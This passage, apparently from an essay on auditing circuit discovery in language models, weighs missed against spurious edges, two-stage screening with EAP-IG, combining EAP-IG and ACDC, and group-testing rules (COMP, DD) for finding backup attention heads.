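Controlling family-wise error excludes nearly every spurious edge, but also 95% of the true ones. At $r = 50$, it is much worse than making no correction.

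The same Bonferroni correction can protect against misses if the null hypothesis is reversed. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) test published circuits for unnecessary edges, with the null hypothesis that an edge matters. They add random paths to the circuit, measure the effect of removing edges from those paths, and reject the null only if removing the tested edge has no greater effect. The correction then limits the chance of wrongly discarding any edge.

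Their test covers only edges that are already in the circuit, so it can't recover one that was left out at the start. It can also reject a useful edge if another edge does the same job. Still, an auditor could apply the same principle when first selecting components, by requiring evidence to exclude a component instead of evidence to include it.

### Screening in two stages

A lenient threshold is easier to justify if the auditor then tests each candidate. Based on its median figures, EAP-IG returns about 3.5 candidates per true edge at its 10% setting and about 7 at its 20% setting. A mechanism with 18 true edges would therefore require roughly 62 or 127 tests.

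Suppose a test costs a tenth as much as a spurious edge. Testing the 62 candidates then costs 6.2 units and can remove up to 44 spurious edges. Testing also makes a lower starting threshold easier to justify. Moving from the 10% setting to the 20% setting adds 65 tests, which cost 6.5 units. At $r = 50$, the move is worthwhile if the 10% setting misses more than 0.7% of the true edges on average, compared with 7.2% if the auditor doesn't test.

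However, the second stage can also discard true edges. If the two stages' errors are independent, overall recall is the product of their recalls. A follow-up test that recognises 95% of true edges would discard 0.9 of the 18 on average. At $r = 50$, those misses add 45 units of cost, slightly more than the 44 that the test saves by removing every spurious edge. At $r = 10$, they add 9, so the test is clearly worth running.

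An auditor shouldn't automatically exclude an edge that fails the test. At the 10% setting, 29% of candidate edges are true. If the test passes 95% of true edges and no spurious ones, an edge that fails still has a 2.0% chance of being true, which is about the threshold for certification. The auditor should compare this updated probability with $1/(1+r)$, as before the test.

The natural follow-up test is to measure each candidate's ablation effect exactly, using both noising and denoising so that the test can detect both AND and OR gates. EAP-IG, the first stage, also estimates ablation effects, so true edges that pass it are probably more likely than other true edges to pass the second stage. The combined recall of the two stages may therefore be higher than the product of their separate recalls. But neither stage would detect a backup component that stays inactive during both.

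### Combining methods by agreement or union

An auditor with two discovery methods can keep the edges that both find or the edges that either finds. Agreement lowers recall and removes spurious edges, while a union raises recall and adds spurious edges. The table applies both rules to EAP-IG and ACDC at their 5% settings. It uses the medians from Tan and colleagues and assumes that the methods' errors are independent. Counts are per true edge:

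| Rule | Missed | Spurious | Loss at $r=1$ | Loss at $r=10$ | Loss at $r=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods agree | 0.292 | 0.06 | **0.36** | 2.99 | 14.67 |
| EAP-IG alone, 5% | 0.071 | 1.02 | 1.09 | **1.73** | 4.57 |
| Either method | 0.017 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 2.18 | 2.85 |
| EAP-IG alone, 10% | 0.000 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 2.46 | **2.46** |

Requiring the methods to agree works very well when the two errors are equally bad, but it would be a poor choice for certification. At $r = 50$, the union is much better than either 5% circuit, but lowering EAP-IG's threshold is better still. It is also generous to assume that the methods' errors are independent. Methods that rely on similar measurements tend to miss the same edges, which makes a union less useful, and to include the same spurious ones, which makes agreement less useful.

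Taking the union of several methods' results makes more sense when the methods miss different components. Adding ACDC to EAP-IG mostly gives another estimate of what matters in the intact model. A search for components that matter after another component fails can find true components that neither method would rank highly at any threshold.

### Testing the omitted components in groups

The most direct check for missed components is to disable the circuit and see what the rest of the model can do. Shi and colleagues ablate the whole circuit and test statistically whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the full model's. If they are, the circuit has missed something relevant to the task. If the test finds no relation, the circuit may be complete, or there may be too few prompts to detect a relation.

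Disabling the whole circuit can also hide a backup. On IOI, the main name movers and their backups both depend on earlier heads. If an auditor disables those earlier heads too, the backups lose the input they need and appear irrelevant. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* could have missed backups for the same reason, although it repeated the search after removing only a core part of the circuit and again found no strong alternative. Disabling only the components that a backup might replace is safer.

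Gong and colleagues removed the three main name movers, which reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so tests of one head at a time understate how much the group matters.

They also checked whether the heads their method selected do the repair. After removing the name movers, they held the eight selected heads at their intact-model outputs, which stops them from responding to the removal. The logit difference fell by another 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for random sets of eight. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Their score agreed in direction with measured repair in 11 of 12 further cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

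Testing candidates in groups could reduce the number of tests such searches need. The idea goes back to 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed pooling blood samples from US Army recruits to screen them for syphilis. Identifying eight backups among 32,491 edges would take at least 105 yes-or-no tests in an ideal series, compared with 32,491 if each edge were tested separately.

The auditor also has to decide what to do with candidates that are still uncertain after testing. *Novel Decoding Algorithm for Noiseless Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2026) describes two standard rules. Combinatorial Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP) rules out every item that appears in a negative test and keeps the rest, so it never misses a true item if the tests are error-free. Definite Defectives (DD) selects an item only if it is the only one in a positive test that COMP has not ruled out, so under the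 same condition it never selects a false item.

Suppose heads 1 and 4 are the true backups among six omitted heads, and an auditor runs four tests:

| Group | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Positive | At least one is a backup |
| 2 and 3 | Negative | Neither is a backup |
| 4 and 5 | Positive | At least one is a backup |
| 3 and 6 | Negative | Neither is a backup |

COMP keeps heads 1, 4 and 5, so it includes one spurious head. DD can't distinguish head 4 from head 5, so it returns only head 1 and misses one backup. COMP is the better rule whenever missing a component is worse than including a spurious one.

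COMP's guarantee depends on a test being positive whenever its group contains a true item, and ablation can break this condition. If heads 1 and 4 can each produce the behaviour alone, removing heads 1 and 2 changes nothing because head 4 still produces it. The test is therefore negative, and COMP wrongly rules out head 1. A group can also test negative if it contains one head that helps the behaviour and another that opposes it.

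Restoring groups of heads avoids the first problem. The auditor disables the main heads and all the omitted ones, leaves the earlier parts of the circuit running, and switches the omitted heads back on one group at a time. Either backup can then restore the behaviour on its own, so every group that contains one tests positive. If two heads work only as a pair, this test would still miss them unless the auditor put both in the same group.
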